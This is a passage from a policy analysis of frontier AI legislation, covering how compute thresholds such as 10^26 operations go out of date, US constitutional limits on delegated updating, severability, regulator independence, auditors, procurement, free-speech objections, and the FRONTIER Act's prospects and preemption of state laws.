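A Korean president can keep the threshold current without waiting for the National Assembly, but could also raise it so far that no model meets it. Korea's constitution offers some protection against abuse by allowing decrees only within a scope that a statute specifically defines. Enforcement has already depended on the government's preferences. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the obligations but promised to suspend fines temporarily.

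### Why compute thresholds go out of date

All three laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which already fails to cover many leading models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. As backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's total includes the later stages of training. American laws count those stages too, so Anthropic's counting method does not explain why the models fall below the threshold.

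The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10²⁶. If they do, Anthropic remains a frontier developer under SB 53, but its duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not cover its smaller models.

Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion about policy. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes him as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, escaped regulation because of the higher threshold. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains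 more efficiently. Anthropic's support for it despite this is fairly good evidence that the old threshold is too high.

The underlying cause is better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

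*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a much faster rate. A commenter replied that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Even at the lower estimate, a threshold that legislators revise every three or four years would be far too high for most of that time.

Thresholds can also become too low. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford large training runs, including for models that are far from the frontier. An agency therefore needs the power to raise or lower the threshold.

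The *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and allows a new under secretary of commerce only to "increase" it by rule. The bill also tells the under secretary to consider advances in algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, both of which currently favor a lower threshold. An under secretary who followed those instructions and cut the threshold to 10²⁵ would exceed their legal authority, because courts would not read "increase" as permission to lower it.

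The sponsors may have feared that officials with the power to lower the compute threshold would use it against small companies. Congress could address this by setting a minimum threshold or by exempting developers that spend little on AI. The bill already imposes extra duties on developers that have spent at least $1 billion over three years, and still more at $10 billion, but only if they have also trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A very efficient developer could therefore spend $10 billion and have no duties under the bill. If meeting either the compute test or the spending test were enough to trigger the duties, it would be much harder to escape the law through better algorithms.

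Measuring something other than compute may also help. Kaplan was responding to an OpenAI proposal to pace development using *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. However, a statute based on loss alone would miss whatever a model gained from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The EU combines a compute threshold with a power to designate capable models below it, which is less tidy but safer.

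#### Two constitutional limits on updating

An American drafter has to word the updating power carefully. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let a president cancel parts of a statute. Congress may still set a figure that applies until an agency chooses another under stated criteria. The specific draft above therefore defines a covered model by 10²⁵ "or" an amount set by rule, instead of saying that the secretary may amend the act.

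Congress cannot copy the veto that lets the European Parliament stop a change to the EU's threshold. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber could not overrule an executive decision by itself. Congress can require officials to submit changes in advance, but blocking one takes a new law, normally with the president's signature.

### Severability clauses

A severability clause tells judges to keep the rest of a law if they strike down part of it. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court removed an exception for government debt collectors from a ban on automated calls to mobile phones, and kept the ban. The statute had a severability clause, but courts usually try to save the rest of a law even without one. The FRONTIER Act has no separate severability section, which is probably a minor defect.

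A severability clause matters less than whether the remaining provisions make sense on their own. The air pollution rule in *Ohio v. EPA* had a clause covering the possible loss of some states, but the Court still stayed the rule, partly because the agency had not explained why its requirements would be justified with fewer states. An AI statute could include its own fallback. For example, it could require developers to file test results confidentially if a court barred mandatory publication.

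### Independent regulators and private auditors

Legislators can give a regulator's leaders fixed terms and protect them from dismissal, so that they stay in office after an election. In the US, this protection has become unreliable. The Supreme Court held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency in this way. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let the president keep members of two employment boards out of office while they sued, although statutes allowed their dismissal only for cause. Britain has fewer constitutional obstacles to protecting regulators. Ofcom, its communications regulator, decided by itself that Wikipedia did not belong in Category 1.

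The FRONTIER Act would not create an independent regulator. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who writes the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". That would be a problem for a regulator with three sets of rules due within 180 days.

The bill spreads some oversight to private auditors, called independent verification organizations. The largest developers must let an auditor examine their safety measures at any time, and the auditor must refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. This makes it harder for an administration to avoid learning about a danger it would prefer to ignore. The arrangement should also survive a claim that it unlawfully gives public power to private bodies. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a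 private company's role in running telecommunications subsidies because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. Under the bill, only the secretary can order a developer to stop. But the government licenses the auditors, so an unsympathetic under secretary could weaken the scheme by licensing very few.

### Procurement conditions

A government can require tests in its own contracts without regulating anyone, and the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling suggests that courts will give it considerable discretion. Officials can update the tests with each new contract, but they can drop them just as easily unless Congress has written the requirement into a statute.

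States can use the same method, and the FRONTIER Act expressly preserves their power to set terms for the AI they buy. California could therefore refuse to buy an untested model even if Congress displaced SB 53, but it could not go much further. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was punishing conduct rather than simply choosing a supplier. A procurement condition that covered models the state never intended to use would be open to the same objection.

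### Objections to relying on statutes

Executive rules can take as long as statutes, because they have to go through consultation and sometimes litigation. Biden's reporting rule never took effect, whereas California passed SB 53 exactly one year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The common criticism that statutes are too slow for AI applies better to Congress, which has debated for years without passing a frontier AI statute.

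A legislature can also repeal what it enacts, but repeal in Congress usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal duty would be fairly safe from a narrow change of majority. Non-enforcement is a greater danger. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending the delay, so the law had little effect for a year even though it was specific.

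The best protection is to have the duty enforced by officials a president could not order to stop, such as state attorneys general. Under the FRONTIER Act, those who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the main duties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Free speech is a stronger objection, because putting an obligation in a statute doesn't protect it from that challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked two California disclosure requirements for online companies. The one in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required platforms to report how they moderated subjects such as hate speech, and the one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court saw both as forcing companies to express opinions on controversial matters.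 A developer could make the same argument against having to publish its views on whether its model is catastrophically dangerous.

Courts are more lenient when a law requires factual information about a product. That a model completed 12 of 40 cyberattack tasks is a fact about a test, while the claim that its risks are acceptable is an opinion and more contestable. The FRONTIER Act is somewhat open to challenge because its auditors judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, though that judgement is the auditor's and not the developer's. A duty to run a specified test and file the results would be easier to defend, since running a test is conduct rather than speech.

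A new statute can also draw the same lawsuits as an old one if its terms are vague. NetChoice, a technology trade association, made this argument about a federal privacy bill in *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"*, warning that an agency would invite challenges by defining terms such as "reasonable training and safeguards." This overstates the problem, because Congress has often told agencies to define what is reasonable, and *Loper Bright* accepts such delegations. But a broad phrase does give challengers more grounds to contest a rule, and an AI statute that told developers only to act "responsibly" would be a poor basis for a testing rule.

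### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is among the most detailed on frontier models. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had released a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees, but it lists no vote.

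The bill would delegate the minimum contents of safety frameworks, the licensing of auditors, and the criteria for deciding when a modified model needs a new report. It would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power that no current statute clearly provides, to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only on a new finding.

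Because the grant of authority is explicit, the major questions doctrine would pose little threat to such an order. Developers would have a stronger due process argument, since courts could hear only constitutional claims until the secretary issued a final order. In return, developers would get a hearing at which the secretary must justify the order.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could prevent a repeat of June 2026, when export controls took Anthropic's models off the market. An administration might get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets. The bill also defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ threshold, so neither the emergency power nor the limit on other powers would apply to a dangerous model trained with less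 compute.

#### What the bill would do to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. California might argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it was already in force, but the bill would also bar states from enforcing such obligations, so the argument is uncertain.

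The June draft would have preempted more state laws than the FRONTIER Act, but only for three years. It would have displaced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sections on frontier developers would also have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, so states could not step in if the federal threshold became obsolete or the new office did very little.

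Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill preempts state law and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but thought a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". That seems the right compromise, because developers would get one set of rules and states would lose only the powers that a working federal regulator had replaced.

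#### Prospects after the elections

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). A bill they introduced in 2025 would make developers put advanced systems through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, which goes well beyond the FRONTIER Act. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating another safety bill, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

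Trump still opposed regulation at that point (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). Voters seem to favour some action, since 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll wanted safety guardrails (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Smith thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

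Democrats will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. The most likely deal would give him the national standard he called for in his December 2025 order in exchange for binding duties on the largest developers. Preemption of state laws would be the hardest part to negotiate, because many Democrats will not want to give up those laws for a federal office that Trump's commerce secretary would run.

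Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again. They could then change "increase" to "adjust" so that the under secretary can lower the compute threshold as well as raise it.
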